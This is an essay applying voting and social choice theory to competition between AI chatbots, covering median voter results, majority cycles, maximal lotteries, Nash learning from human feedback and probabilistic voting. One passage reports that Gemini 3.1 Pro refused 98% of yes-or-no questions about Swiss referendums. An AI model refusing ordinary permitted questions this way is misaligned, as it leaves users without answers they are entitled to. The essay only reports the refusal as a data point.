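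Primaries may not be the main cause of divergence in the House. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House*, which measured district opinion with surveys, found evidence against explanations based on primary voters. Its results fit better with the view that political elites are polarized. Hall also cites research on seven states that found no sign that introducing primaries had increased polarization. But a chatbot can survive on the users it already has, unlike a party's nominee, who must then face the whole electorate.

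According to Grofman, a large study of party platforms in many countries found that parties compete mostly by stressing the issues on which they already have an advantage, and less by taking opposite sides of the same issue. An AI company might likewise compete on coding or price and face little pressure over how cautious its chatbot is.

### Language models and Swiss voters

The Swiss government sends citizens a booklet explaining each federal proposal they vote on. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave language models text from these booklets for 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked for a yes or no on each. In the main test, the models saw only a short summary in German. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time, which left eight leading models.

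In a yes-or-no referendum, the winning side normally includes the median voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the popular vote on 97.9% of the proposals and xAI's Grok 4.20 on 60.4%. The other six models were between 69.6% and 95.8%. The models agreed with the winning side less often when it had at most 55% of the vote, at rates from 38.5% to 92.3%.

The low end of the range means little, because Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, and a model that rejected all of them would have matched the voters about 54% of the time. The high end may partly reflect models remembering the results, since their training data probably included news reports of them. Barmettler checked for this by looking at referendums held after a model's release. Agreement fell from 80% to 75% for Cohere's Command A and from 75% to 62.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Neither drop was statistically significant,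 but each model had only eight such referendums. The check also does little to explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score.

Barmettler also compared the models' answers with the positions of political parties, and the result depended on the type of question. On a questionnaire about 75 policy proposals, 66 models were generally closest to left-wing parties and furthest from the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most of the eight models were closest to the centrist party Die Mitte. They were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums.

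Barmettler gives a simpler explanation for this than convergence on the centre. Left-wing parties more often recommended change, so a model that tends to reject proposals will move away from them whatever its politics. Grok and Mistral Large voted no about as often on conservative proposals as on progressive ones.

Even a perfect match with Swiss voters would be weak evidence for the median voter theorem, because the preferences of users and raters in many countries shape these models, and their median may be far from the Swiss one.

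### Why similar answers do not prove that voting caused them

On the questionnaire, the average pair among 19 leading models from different families had an agreement score of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. There was no detectable difference in position between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones. The models differed more on the referendums, where the share of proposals they approved in German ranged from 6% for Grok to 65% for Llama.

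Selection by voters would tend to make models alike if the voters wanted similar things. Training on much the same text, copying other developers' methods, or learning from other models' answers would also tend to make them alike. Barmettler considers training on human preferences the leading explanation, and cites research in which models started near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. Barmettler also argues that the similarity of Chinese and Western models is evidence against the original training data being the main cause, although their data may overlap a good deal.

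Training on human preferences uses raters' votes, but developers choose the raters and write their instructions. If several companies gave their raters similar instructions, their models could become alike without converging on what the public wants.

Changes over time offer a better clue, because if repeated votes were still moving models towards some position, newer versions should be closer to it than older ones. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer model had moved in one political direction in six pairs and in the other direction in six. This suggests there was no strong common drift, though a test with so few pairs could easily have missed one. The result would also fit models that had already reached that position. A more informative test would take two companies whose users want different things and check whether each company's successive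 versions moved towards what its own users want.

### Competition that rewards being different

When people choose an AI system for themselves, a developer may gain by making its system different from its rivals' systems. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies people who use AI to produce content and do worse when others produce the same thing. The paper's example is the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer.

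Suppose two players use the same chatbot, which suggests one answer that is certain to be valid and another that has a 60% chance of being valid. A valid answer scores a point only if the other player gives a different one, so neither scores if both always give the safe answer. The outcome is stable when each player gives the safe answer 62.5% of the time, because both answers then earn 0.375 points on average (1 × 0.375 for the safe one and 0.6 × 0.625 for the risky one). With ten players, the figure falls to about 51%. But in a head-to-head vote on which answer is better, the safe answer would win every time.

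Raghavan proves more generally that stronger competition produces more variety, though still less than would be best for the players as a group. In the two-player example, the players' combined score is highest if each gives the safe answer only half the time. Players vary their answers too little because a player who gives the popular answer ignores the harm to others who give it too.

Experiments in which language models played Scattergories supported this. Which model did best depended on how many players were competing, and models that looked worse on their own could still keep some users. Switching to a different model produced more variety than rewording the request. These results apply to work such as advertising or fiction, where an answer is less useful if others get the same one, but not to tasks such as calculating tax, where a correct answer is just as useful when others get it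 too.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) adds platforms, which each choose a model and then compete for users. Each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best, and a platform's payoff is its share of users weighted by how well it serves them. One example has two types of user, which we can call writers and programmers. Model X scores 0.90 for writers and 0.35 for programmers, and model Y scores 0.85 and 0.80.

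The table uses these scores to compare a majority vote, which gives everyone the same model, with the stable outcome when two platforms compete.

| Share of writers | Majority vote selects | Average score | Two platforms offer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Y | 0.82 | Y and Y | 0.82 |
| 48% | Y | 0.82 | X and Y | 0.85 |
| 52% | X | 0.64 | X and Y | 0.85 |
| 60% | X | 0.68 | X and X | 0.68 |

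When writers make up 52% of users, the vote selects X, even though writers gain only 0.05 from it and programmers lose 0.45. Programmers avoid this loss when platforms compete, because one platform does better by serving programmers alone than by splitting all the users with its rival.

Once writers make up about 58% of users, both platforms offer X, and programmers are as badly off as under the vote. Wei and colleagues show more generally that platforms can all choose the same model when one type of user is dominant enough. In the example here, a third platform would help programmers. With writers at 60%, it would earn 0.32 by offering Y to programmers but only about 0.23 by offering X like the others.

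A wider choice of models does not always help, however. When Wei and colleagues added a third model to their example with equal numbers of each type, both platforms switched to it, and the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.84. They also found cases in which platforms keep switching models in response to one another and never reach a stable outcome.

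## Why there may be no stable winner when several issues are at stake

The median voter's ideal point is sure to beat every rival only when all the voters' disagreements fit on a single scale. Chatbot users may disagree about caution, the length of answers and which skills the developer should improve first. With two or more issues, usually no version beats all the others, and a series of majority votes can lead back to a version that was voted out earlier.

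The simplest case is competition for a shared resource. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide among three groups of users of equal size, and each group wants as much as possible.

| Version | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 | C |
| C | 45 | 0 | 55 | A |

B beats A because groups 2 and 3 both get more from B. C then beats B with the votes of groups 1 and 3, and A beats C with the votes of groups 1 and 2. A developer who kept testing these three versions against each other would keep replacing one with another indefinitely.

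No division of effort would end the cycle. In any division, at least one group gets some effort, and sharing that effort between the other two makes both of them better off, so the new division wins by two groups to one. For example, an equal split loses to A.

The majority's preferences in this example go in a circle even though each group's are consistent. Group 1, for instance, prefers A to C and C to B.

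### When one version can beat all the others

Most disagreements about a chatbot's behaviour are less stark than this, because a change that suits one user often suits others too. In 1967, the economist Charles Plott worked out the conditions a stable winner must meet. In Duggan's presentation of the theorem, if the number of voters is odd, a version that no other version beats must be one voter's favourite. The remaining voters must also pair off so that the two in each pair want to move away from that version in exactly opposite directions.

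Suppose five users rate caution and length on scales from 0 to 10, and each votes for the version closest to their ideal point in straight-line distance. Their ideal points, written as (caution, length), are (5, 5), (3, 5), (9, 5), (5, 2) and (5, 6). A version at (5, 5) meets Plott's condition because the other four users form two pairs who want opposite changes, one pair in caution and the other in length. Any change pleases at most one member of each pair and displeases the user at (5, 5), so it gets at most two of the five votes.

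Now suppose the user at (9, 5) decides that answers should be slightly longer and moves to (9, 6). The users at (3, 5) and (9, 6) no longer lie in exactly opposite directions from (5, 5). A version at (4.95, 5.25) is closer than (5, 5) to the users at (3, 5), (5, 6) and (9, 6), so it wins by three votes to two. Some other version can beat this one, and the same is true of every possible version.

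The position (5, 5) is still the median on each scale. A developer who changed only one trait at a time would stop there, since no such change would win a majority, but a challenger that changes both traits at once can win.

Duggan expects Plott's condition to fail for almost any set of voters. It requires voters' preferences to oppose each other exactly, so even the slightest change in one voter's preferences can violate it.

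### The power of whoever picks the challengers

If no version beats all the others, the order of the challengers can decide the result. A developer who wants A to win can test B against C first and then put the winner, C, against A. A developer who prefers B can start with C against A and bring in B last. The developer can choose the outcome this way even if everyone votes honestly and the majority decides every vote.

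McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when there are several issues and majority preferences go in circles, a chain of challengers, each beating the last by majority vote, can generally lead from almost any version to almost any other. The theorem's only conditions on the voters are that their preferences vary smoothly enough and that no two voters have matching preferences in any region.

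Such a chain can even end at a version that everybody likes less than the first one. Suppose the developer can leave some effort unused and starts by giving the three groups 33, 33 and 34 units.

| Vote | Version in service | Challenger | Groups that vote for the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (33, 33, 34) | (0, 34, 35) | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (0, 34, 35) | (1, 0, 36) | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 36) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 |

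In each vote, two groups gain one unit each and the third loses everything. After three votes, the developer is using 3 units of effort instead of 100, and all three groups are far worse off.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what a manipulator needs in order to do this in practice. A developer would have to know every voter's preferences and be free to propose as many challengers as necessary, however different they are from the version in service. Voters would also have to notice and act on tiny differences, and users comparing (5, 5) with (4.95, 5.25) probably would not.

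Testing AI versions does meet one of the conditions. Feld and colleagues point out that voters who know the whole list of proposals in advance can vote strategically and so limit the manipulator's power. Users who see one challenger at a time and don't know what comes next can do little except vote for the version they prefer.

### Why votes usually stay near the centre

McKelvey's theorem shows what can happen, but not how many votes it would take. Feld and colleagues use geometry to give an idea of the number. With two issues, a median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If one version beats all the others, every median line passes through it. Otherwise, the smallest circle that touches every median line, which political scientists call the yolk, shows roughly where the centre of opinion is, and its radius measures how far the voters are from having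 a stable winner.

Feld and colleagues prove that a challenger always loses if its distance from the centre of the yolk exceeds the current version's by more than twice the yolk's radius. One vote can therefore move the outcome outwards by at most two radii, and ten votes by at most twenty. From any starting point, the person who picks the challengers can reach any position closer to the centre in one or two votes.

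After one of the five users has moved, the yolk has a radius of about 0.16 and its centre is near (4.98, 5.16). Reaching a version five steps from the centre would take at least 16 votes in a row, each with a carefully chosen challenger. The path would have to swing back and forth across the space in ever larger jumps.

Developers usually build each version from an earlier one, which makes outward movement even harder. Feld and colleagues give an example in which the yolk has a radius of 1 and no challenger may be more than 6 steps from the version in service. At a distance of 2 from the centre, one vote can still move the outcome outwards by 2. This falls to about 0.6 at a distance of 10 and 0.2 at 30.

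These results assume that voters judge versions by straight-line distance. They don't cover the three groups dividing 100 units, because each group cares only about its own share and no compromise attracts all of them. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, but it can be large when there are only three. Disputes among many users about tone or caution should therefore be much more stable than a fight among a few large groups over what the developer builds next.

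This holds even if nobody plans the challengers. *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models* (Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel, 1981) studies a process that picks each new winner at random from the positions that beat the current one. If the voters come close to meeting Plott's condition, the winners stay concentrated around the centre in the long run, even though a chain of votes could in principle lead anywhere. This is one of the main results on why McKelvey's chaos theorem seldom matters.

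A developer can add stability by requiring more than a bare majority. With the five users, a challenger to (5, 5) can get three votes but never four, so a rule requiring four would keep that version in service. *The Evolution of Collective Choice under Majority Rule* (Okada and Sawa, 2020) analysed this kind of rule when challengers appear at random and voters occasionally make mistakes. If the required majority is high enough, in the long run the process favours the versions whose worst possible defeat is smallest. If a Condorcet winner exists, it prevails under any majority requirement. With a high threshold, however, a poor version may stay in service for a long time, because only voters' mistakes can dislodge it.

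### Rivals who keep each other guessing

Two competing companies face a different problem from a developer testing challengers, because each may have to choose its next version before seeing the other's. With several issues, if one company is certain to choose a particular position, the other can usually beat it. Each company therefore has a reason to be unpredictable, as in rock, paper, scissors. Game theorists call a plan to choose at random, with set probabilities, a mixed strategy.

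Even when rival companies are unpredictable, there are some versions they have no reason to choose. Setting ties aside, one version covers another if it beats that version and everything that version beats. A company that wants only to win gains nothing from a covered version, since the version that covers it does at least as well against any opponent. The versions that nothing covers form the uncovered set. Feld and colleagues' results imply that the centre of the yolk covers everything more than four yolk radii away. For the five users, the uncovered set therefore lies within about 0.66 of the centre.

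Duggan and Jackson (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition*, proved that contests over several issues do have stable pairs of mixed strategies. The main obstacle was ties, because a small change of position can abruptly turn an indifferent voter into a supporter. Their proof therefore lets indifferent voters break ties with a biased coin. They also proved that if voters treat the two rivals alike, rivals who care only about winning choose positions in the "deep" uncovered set, a slightly broader version of the uncovered set that allows for ties.

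Duggan concludes from this work that if one version beats all the others and voters' wishes then shift very slightly, there may no longer be a stable winner, but the rivals' mixed strategies will still put almost all their probability on positions close to the old one. With the five users, one person's change of mind leaves no stable winner, but it gives neither company a good reason to go far from (5, 5).

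### A lottery that no version can beat

When no single version can win outright, there may still be a random mixture of versions that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head votes. Such a mixture is called a maximal lottery, and one can find it by hand for the three divisions of effort.

Suppose the groups now have four, three and two users. B beats A by five votes to four, a margin of 1. C beats B by six to three, a margin of 3, and A beats C by seven to two, a margin of 5. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of using each version. The lottery must at least tie with each version on average:

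1. Against A, the lottery gains 1 vote whenever it produces B and loses 5 whenever it produces C. For a tie, b = 5c.
2. Against B, it gains 3 votes with C and loses 1 with A, so a = 3c.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so 3c + 5c + c = 1. This gives a = 3/9, b = 5/9 and c = 1/9.
4. Against C, it gains 5 votes with A and loses 3 with B. Since 5 × 3/9 equals 3 × 5/9, this is also a tie.

A mixture that ties with every version also ties with every mixture of them, so nothing beats it. If the groups were the same size, all the margins would be equal and each version would make up a third of the mixture.

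The result can look odd. Group 1 is the largest, but the lottery gives it about 22 units of effort on average, compared with 50 for group 2 and 28 for group 3. Head-to-head margins determine the mixture, and they don't register how much effort each group gains or loses. (The method does carry a guarantee about average welfare under certain assumptions.)

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), a maximal lottery puts all its weight on one option exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, it usually mixes only a few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, it used fewer than four on average. The paper concedes that many people would object to choosing a president this way, and suggests using it for repeated, low-stakes decisions such as where colleagues should have lunch. A chatbot's answers are more like the lunch decision, because the system can make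 a new draw for each request.

Ordinary testing, with one version in service at a time, does not produce this lottery. If each challenger is picked at random from A, B and C, every version is in service a third of the time, whatever the margins, because each one loses to exactly one of the others.

Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a process that approximates the maximal lottery. An urn holds balls, each labeled with the name of a version. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and chooses between the versions, and the losing ball gets the winner's name. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random name, so that no version disappears for good. If the urn is large and these random changes are rare, each version's share of the wins settles close to the maximal lottery.

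This resembles natural selection in a population, and a company could imitate it by keeping many versions in service and replacing losers with copies of winners. Brandl and Brandt warn that a close match may require a very large urn and very many rounds. Keeping only one version in service amounts to using an urn with one ball.

### Training a chatbot against its rivals

Standard training on human preferences gives each answer one score, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. If A scores more than C and C scores more than B, then A must score more than B, even if the majority prefers B to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, scores can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycles.

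Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, does without scores. The developer first trains a model that takes a request and two answers and estimates what share of people would prefer the first. Two chatbots then play against each other, and training adjusts each one so that people would more often prefer its answers to its opponent's. If π and π′ stand for the two chatbots' policies, meaning how often each gives every possible answer, the aim is to find the π that achieves

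max over π of min over π′ of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s answer).

The method looks for the policy that does best against its worst-case opponent. The game is the same for both players, so the best result either can guarantee is 50%. No rival policy beats a policy that guarantees 50%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that such a policy is also a maximal lottery over answers.

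Whether this policy mixes answers depends on whether there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats all the others. If there is one, always giving it is unbeatable. If there is none, a chatbot that always gave the same answer would lose to a rival that always gave whichever answer beats it, so an unbeatable chatbot has to mix. Without ties, it has to mix at least three answers, because if it mixed only two, one would beat the other and the chatbot would do better to drop the loser. A cycle among lower-ranked answers doesn't make mixing necessary. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, and the unbeatable policy always gives the fourth.

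*Jackpot!* also reports an experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The researchers invented a population of three equal groups whose combined rankings of red, green and blue formed a cycle, and generated 2,048 comparisons from it. They then trained the model to name a favourite colour. After standard RLHF, it always named green, although the preferences did not favour green. After training by a self-play method related to Nash learning, it named each colour about 33% of the time.

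Liu and colleagues see this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences. It does so across the answers as a whole, but a user who asks once gets a single answer drawn at random, which may suit somebody else instead. The theorem also describes an ideal case. In practice, developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which keeps some variety under standard RLHF and prevents Nash learning from reaching the exact lottery.

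### How common cycles are

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly drawing the share of people with each ranking, and about 6% of the populations had a cycle. Under their assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

The chance that some answer beats all the others also falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three judges, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers would about halve it. With many judges, it is almost inversely proportional to the number of answers.

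These results are weaker evidence about public disagreement than they seem. In Liu and colleagues' main model, every answer has a weight, and each judge independently ranks the answers at random, tending to put those with higher weights first. The chance that a judge prefers one answer to another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so in a large enough population the higher-weighted answer would always win, and there would be no cycles unless some weights were equal. The cycles come mainly from asking a few judges about many answers. This is a problem for training data, which often has few judges, but it doesn't show that users as a whole have cyclic preferences.

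Evidence from data is thin and mostly indirect. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One cycle involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model. The voters were performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, rather than people. People who care about different qualities might produce similar cycles, but a subject was counted if any set of three measures produced a cycle, so the count does not show how often a typical comparison would produce one.

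*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately constructs cycles in ratings of chatbot answers by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. One answer might beat a second on honesty, while the second beats a third on helpfulness and the third beats the first on another criterion. This shows that answers can rank differently on different criteria, which makes cycles possible, but not that voters who weigh all the criteria together would produce them.

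Older evidence suggests that cycles are uncommon. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) reports that pairwise competitions rarely show much cyclic behaviour, and Brandl and Brandt note that real elections frequently have a Condorcet winner. Elections usually have few candidates, though, whereas a chatbot can produce any number of answers to the same request.

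Neither Liu and colleagues nor *Jackpot!* measured cycles in the votes of real raters, and doing so would be hard with ordinary training data. A reliable test needs many people to judge all three pairs among the same three answers. With one judge per pair, chance alone can create a cycle even when there is a Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example with five voters.

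## What rivals converge on when votes are uncertain

The median voter theorem assumes that everyone votes for whichever of two versions is better for them, however slight the difference. Real users misread answers, get distracted, or like one version for reasons unrelated to the issue. Models of probabilistic voting therefore assume that a larger difference makes a voter more likely, but never certain, to choose the better version. Two rivals still tend to converge in these models, but on the position that gives voters the highest average welfare, which may not be the median.

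A common version of the model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each voter separately. Let u_i(x) be the benefit that voter i gets from version x. The probability that voter i chooses x over y is then

σ(β_i × (u_i(x) − u_i(y))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

β_i is the voter's choice sharpness. At zero, the voter is equally likely to pick either version. When β_i is large, even a small difference in benefit makes the choice nearly certain. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, explain the formula by supposing that voters see each version's benefit with a random error and pick the version that looks better. A larger β_i means smaller errors.

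As Duggan points out, votes can be uncertain even when voters know exactly what they want, because the rivals may lack some of the facts about them. The mathematics is the same as when the voters themselves are erratic.

### The median against the mean

*Equilibrium in spatial voting* (Hinich, 1977) called the median voter result an artifact. According to *A Theory of Voting in Large Elections* (McKelvey and Patty, 1999), Hinich constructed examples with uncertain votes in which rivals settled away from the median. When voters' losses grew with the square of distance, the rivals settled at the mean of the voters' ideal points.

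This can happen with the seven users from the earlier example, whose ideal points have a median of 4 and a mean of 36/7 (about 5.1). Suppose each user's loss is the squared distance between the version and their ideal point. The table shows what each user gains if the version at the mean replaces the one at the median, and how likely that user is to vote for the replacement.

| User's ideal point | Gain from the mean | Chance of voting for it, β = 0.1 | Chance of voting for it, β = 1 |
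|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.2 | 31% | under 1% |
| 2 | −5.9 | 36% | under 1% |
| 3 | −3.6 | 41% | 3% |
| 4 | −1.3 | 47% | 21% |
| 7 | 5.6 | 64% | over 99% |
| 9 | 10.1 | 73% | over 99% |
| 10 | 12.4 | 78% | over 99% |
| All seven | 9.1 | 3.69 expected votes | 3.24 expected votes |

At β = 0.1, the mean wins with 52.7% of the expected vote. At β = 1, it loses with 46.3%. If everyone voted with certainty, it would get three votes out of seven, or 42.9%. The two positions tie at a β of about 0.48.

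This happens because of the shape of σ, which is almost a straight line near zero. There, a voter's chance of choosing a version rises by about β/4 for each unit of benefit. When β is low, all seven users are on this straight part, so the expected vote roughly adds up their gains and losses. When β is high, most of them are on the flat part of the curve, and the user at 10 counts no more than the user at 7, despite gaining more than twice as much.

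Blunt choices also make contests close, so a developer needs more votes to get a reliable result. If 1,000 users with this mix of ideal points voted once each at β = 0.1, the version at the mean would win about 95% of the time. At β = 0.01, it would need more than 60,000 votes to win as often.

### Why rivals converge on average welfare

The general result takes only a little calculus. Suppose each rival wants as many expected votes as possible.

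1. Against a rival at y, a version at x expects a number of votes equal to the sum of σ(β_i(u_i(x) − u_i(y))) over all voters.
2. A tiny move changes each voter's probability by the slope of σ, times β_i, times u_i′(x), the rate at which that voter's benefit changes with x.
3. If both rivals are at the same position, the difference in benefit is zero for every voter, and the slope of σ at zero is 1/4. A tiny move therefore gains votes in proportion to the sum of β_i u_i′(x).
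4. Neither rival can gain from a tiny move only if the sum of β_i u_i′(x) is zero.

The last condition is also the condition for maximising the sum of β_i u_i(x), which is total welfare with each voter weighted by how sharply they choose. If every voter's benefit falls faster and faster with distance, only one position meets this condition.

Two rivals at different positions, x and y, can't be stable either. Each can get half the expected votes by copying the other, so if the pair were stable, each would get exactly half, and no position could get more than half against x or y. Two rivals both at x would then also be stable, and so would two both at y. Both positions would therefore have to meet the condition in step 4, but only one position does.

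With squared losses, the condition puts both rivals at the weighted mean of the users' ideal points. If all seven users have the same β, that mean is 36/7, or about 5.14. If the user at 10 chooses twice as sharply as the others, the mean rises to 5.75.

The formula contains only the product of β and the benefit, so doubling how much a user cares has the same effect as doubling that user's β. This means the votes alone aren't enough to tell whether a user cares a great deal or merely reads the answers carefully. In the earlier example, caution mattered twice as much to the users at 7, 9 and 10. That made no difference when votes were certain, but with uncertain votes and squared losses it moves the rivals from 5.1 to 6.2.

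Whether uncertain votes favour the mean depends on how harm grows with distance. If harm is proportional to distance, the median is best for average welfare, and 4 remains unbeaten among the seven users at any β.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, proved a similar result for two parties that promise transfers of income between groups. If the parties have the same beliefs about every voter's leanings, both promise the distribution that "an omnipotent Benthamite government" would impose, which maximises the sum of everyone's benefits. Nobody in the model aims at this, since the voters are selfish and the parties want votes. Banks and Duggan (2005), in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, later brought much of this work together and derived Hinich's mean as a special case of weighted welfare.

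### More issues and more rivals

Uncertainty can also remove the instability that arises with several issues. In the previous section, five users rated caution and length, and after one of them changed position, every possible version would lose a vote to some other version. If their votes are uncertain enough and their losses grow with the square of distance, two rivals settle at the users' mean, a caution of 5.4 and a length of 4.8.

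The same goes for the three groups dividing 100 units of a developer's effort, where an equal split lost to (50, 50, 0) when votes were certain.

Now suppose that extra effort brings each group diminishing returns, so that its benefit is the logarithm of the effort it gets. At β = 1, a group offered x units by one version and y by the other chooses the first with probability x/(x + y). Groups 1 and 2 each choose the equal split 40% of the time, and group 3 always does, so the equal split wins with 60% of the expected vote. Taking everything from one group now loses more votes than sharing it between the other two gains, and no other division can beat the equal split.

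McKelvey and Patty extend the result to any number of candidates, even though three or more rivals usually have no stable positions when votes are certain. Voters in their model know that a single vote almost never decides a large election, so each person's choice depends little on policy and largely on random likes and dislikes. But the small effects of policy add up across many voters, and in a large enough electorate it is stable for all candidates to choose the position with the highest total welfare.

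People who compare chatbot answers have little at stake in any one comparison, which may make them careless and so keep β low, even though they probably don't calculate their chance of deciding the outcome.

The mean voter's favourite can also be hard to beat when votes are certain. Caplin and Nalebuff proved that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win, the mean voter's favourite can't lose, however many issues there are. A developer who replaces the current version only if a challenger wins by a wide margin could therefore keep a version at the mean indefinitely.

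### When choices are too sharp

The derivation shows where rivals must be if they are stable, but it doesn't show that they are stable there. For the seven users at β = 1, every position loses to some challenger. A version at 4.1 beats one at 4 with 54.8% of the expected vote, and small steps upward keep winning until the version reaches the mean. A version at 4 then beats the one at the mean with 53.7%, and the process can start again.

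Among the seven users, no version beats the mean until β reaches about 0.47, when a version just below 4 can. For the three groups, (50, 50, 0) beats the equal split again once β passes about 2.7.

Lindbeck and Weibull give a general condition that guarantees stability. Uncertainty about voters must be high enough, relative to how fast their benefits diminish, that each extra promise wins fewer votes than the last. This condition is much stricter than necessary. For the seven users on a scale from 1 to 10, it guarantees stability only when β is below about 0.006. It also depends on the exact distribution of the errors. Logarithmic benefits satisfy it with the logistic formula at β = 1, but no benefit function satisfies it if the errors are normally distributed.

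These failures led to a dispute about whether the median matters in real elections. *Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) shows that if voters even slightly prefer one candidate for reasons other than policy, no position near the median is stable. It suggests that the median voter theorem therefore doesn't apply to representative democracy.

Banks and Duggan reply that the median still matters. Stable mixed strategies still exist, and as votes become nearly certain, these strategies put almost all their weight on positions close to the median. So rivals should stay close to the median when users' votes are nearly certain, and settle where average welfare is highest when votes are much less certain.

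The size of each change matters too. At β = 1, a developer who tests steps of 0.1 will move from the median to about the mean and stay there, because only a large jump can beat it. At β = 100, the same developer never leaves the median, because a step of 0.1 is large enough to make nearly every vote certain, and 4.1 loses to 4. Gradual training on people's comparisons may therefore lead to the mean where tests of very different versions would keep moving the winner away from it.

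### Whose choices respond most

Rivals gain votes only from people whose choices they can change. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, voters may like one party for reasons unrelated to its current promises, and each party knows only roughly how strong this loyalty is. A party's chance of winning a voter over depends on how likely that voter is to be close to indifferent when both parties promise the same thing.

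Suppose two companies each divide 100 units of effort among the three groups. When the companies offer the same thing, group 1 picks either with equal probability, group 2 picks the first company 90% of the time and group 3 picks the second company 90% of the time. With the logistic formula, a group's weight is p(1 − p), where p is its chance of picking the first company, so the weights are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09. With logarithmic benefits, effort is proportional to weight, so both companies give 58 units to the undecided group and 21 to each of the others, and neither favors its own supporters over its rival's.

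Brand names and habit can create this kind of loyalty among AI users, and so can familiarity with the current version, such as having learned how to word requests to it. Anonymous comparisons remove most of these effects, so undecided users should have less of an advantage on a site like Arena than in open competition between companies.

Evidence that undecided voters gain from their position is mixed at best. Larcinese, Snyder and Testa (2010), in *Testing Models of Distributive Politics using Exit Polls to Measure Voters’ Preferences*, used survey data to compare US states between 1978 and 2002. States with many swing voters received no more federal spending than states with more loyal voters. Spending by state is a crude measure of what politicians offer particular voters, but it should have shown a strong effect if there was one.

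In the model from *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics* (Dixit and Londregan, 1994), both parties court swing voters if they can deliver benefits to every group equally well, but each may favour its own supporters if it is better at helping them. Similarly, an AI company that understands its existing customers' work much better than its rival does could get more votes per unit of effort by serving them.

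Many people in a user test never express a preference. Lindbeck and Weibull also studied voters who stay at home when they see too little difference between the parties. The parties still converge, but undecided voters lose their advantage because they seldom vote. The parties now treat best the voters who lean towards one party but could either vote or stay at home. By the same logic, a developer who counts only voluntary ratings has most to gain from users who nearly always skip the rating but could be persuaded to give one.

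According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters differ in expertise, attention and consistency, and researchers often model this by giving each rater a separate β, a parameter for how reliably their choices follow their preferences. When developers pool the votes of such raters, careful experts influence the result more than distracted amateurs. This helps if the experts are better at spotting mistakes. If the raters disagree about taste, such as how formal a chatbot should be, it just gives some people's taste more weight.

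Political models contain the same bias. In *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (1996), parties compete for both votes and campaign contributions, and act as if they were maximising a weighted sum of the welfare of informed voters and members of interest groups. In Tabellini and Matějka's *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, voters choose how much attention to give, and they give more when they have more at stake, when information is easier to get and when they start out more uncertain. As a result, voters with extreme views gain influence, and parties provide too little of the goods that benefit everyone. A small improvement in accuracy for all users might similarly win a developer fewer votes than a feature that a few users watch closely.

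A rival that wants only to win, whatever the margin, may use different weights. Lindbeck and Weibull found that when two such parties compete and one is more popular, both favour the more popular party's supporters. A vote changes the winner only if the other votes are tied, and such a tie is more likely when the remaining voter supports the more popular party. The difference in weights disappears when the parties are equally popular.

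### Loyalties that keep rivals apart

These results assume that voters' loyalties don't depend on the policy both rivals offer, so a voter who prefers one candidate when both offer the same policy would still prefer that candidate if both switched to another. Krasa and Polborn (2012), in *Political competition between differentiated candidates*, show that when this holds for every voter, rivals converge in any equilibrium where each would do worse by changing policy. When it doesn't, they may choose different policies even though both care only about winning.

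Suppose one company's chatbot is much more capable than another's, and users want a more capable system to be more cautious because it could do more damage. Neither company can quickly change how capable its chatbot is, but both can change how cautious it is. In Krasa and Polborn's model, the more capable chatbot would end up more cautious than its rival. Better research into what users want brings rivals closer together when they differ because of their own convictions, but it would not do so here.

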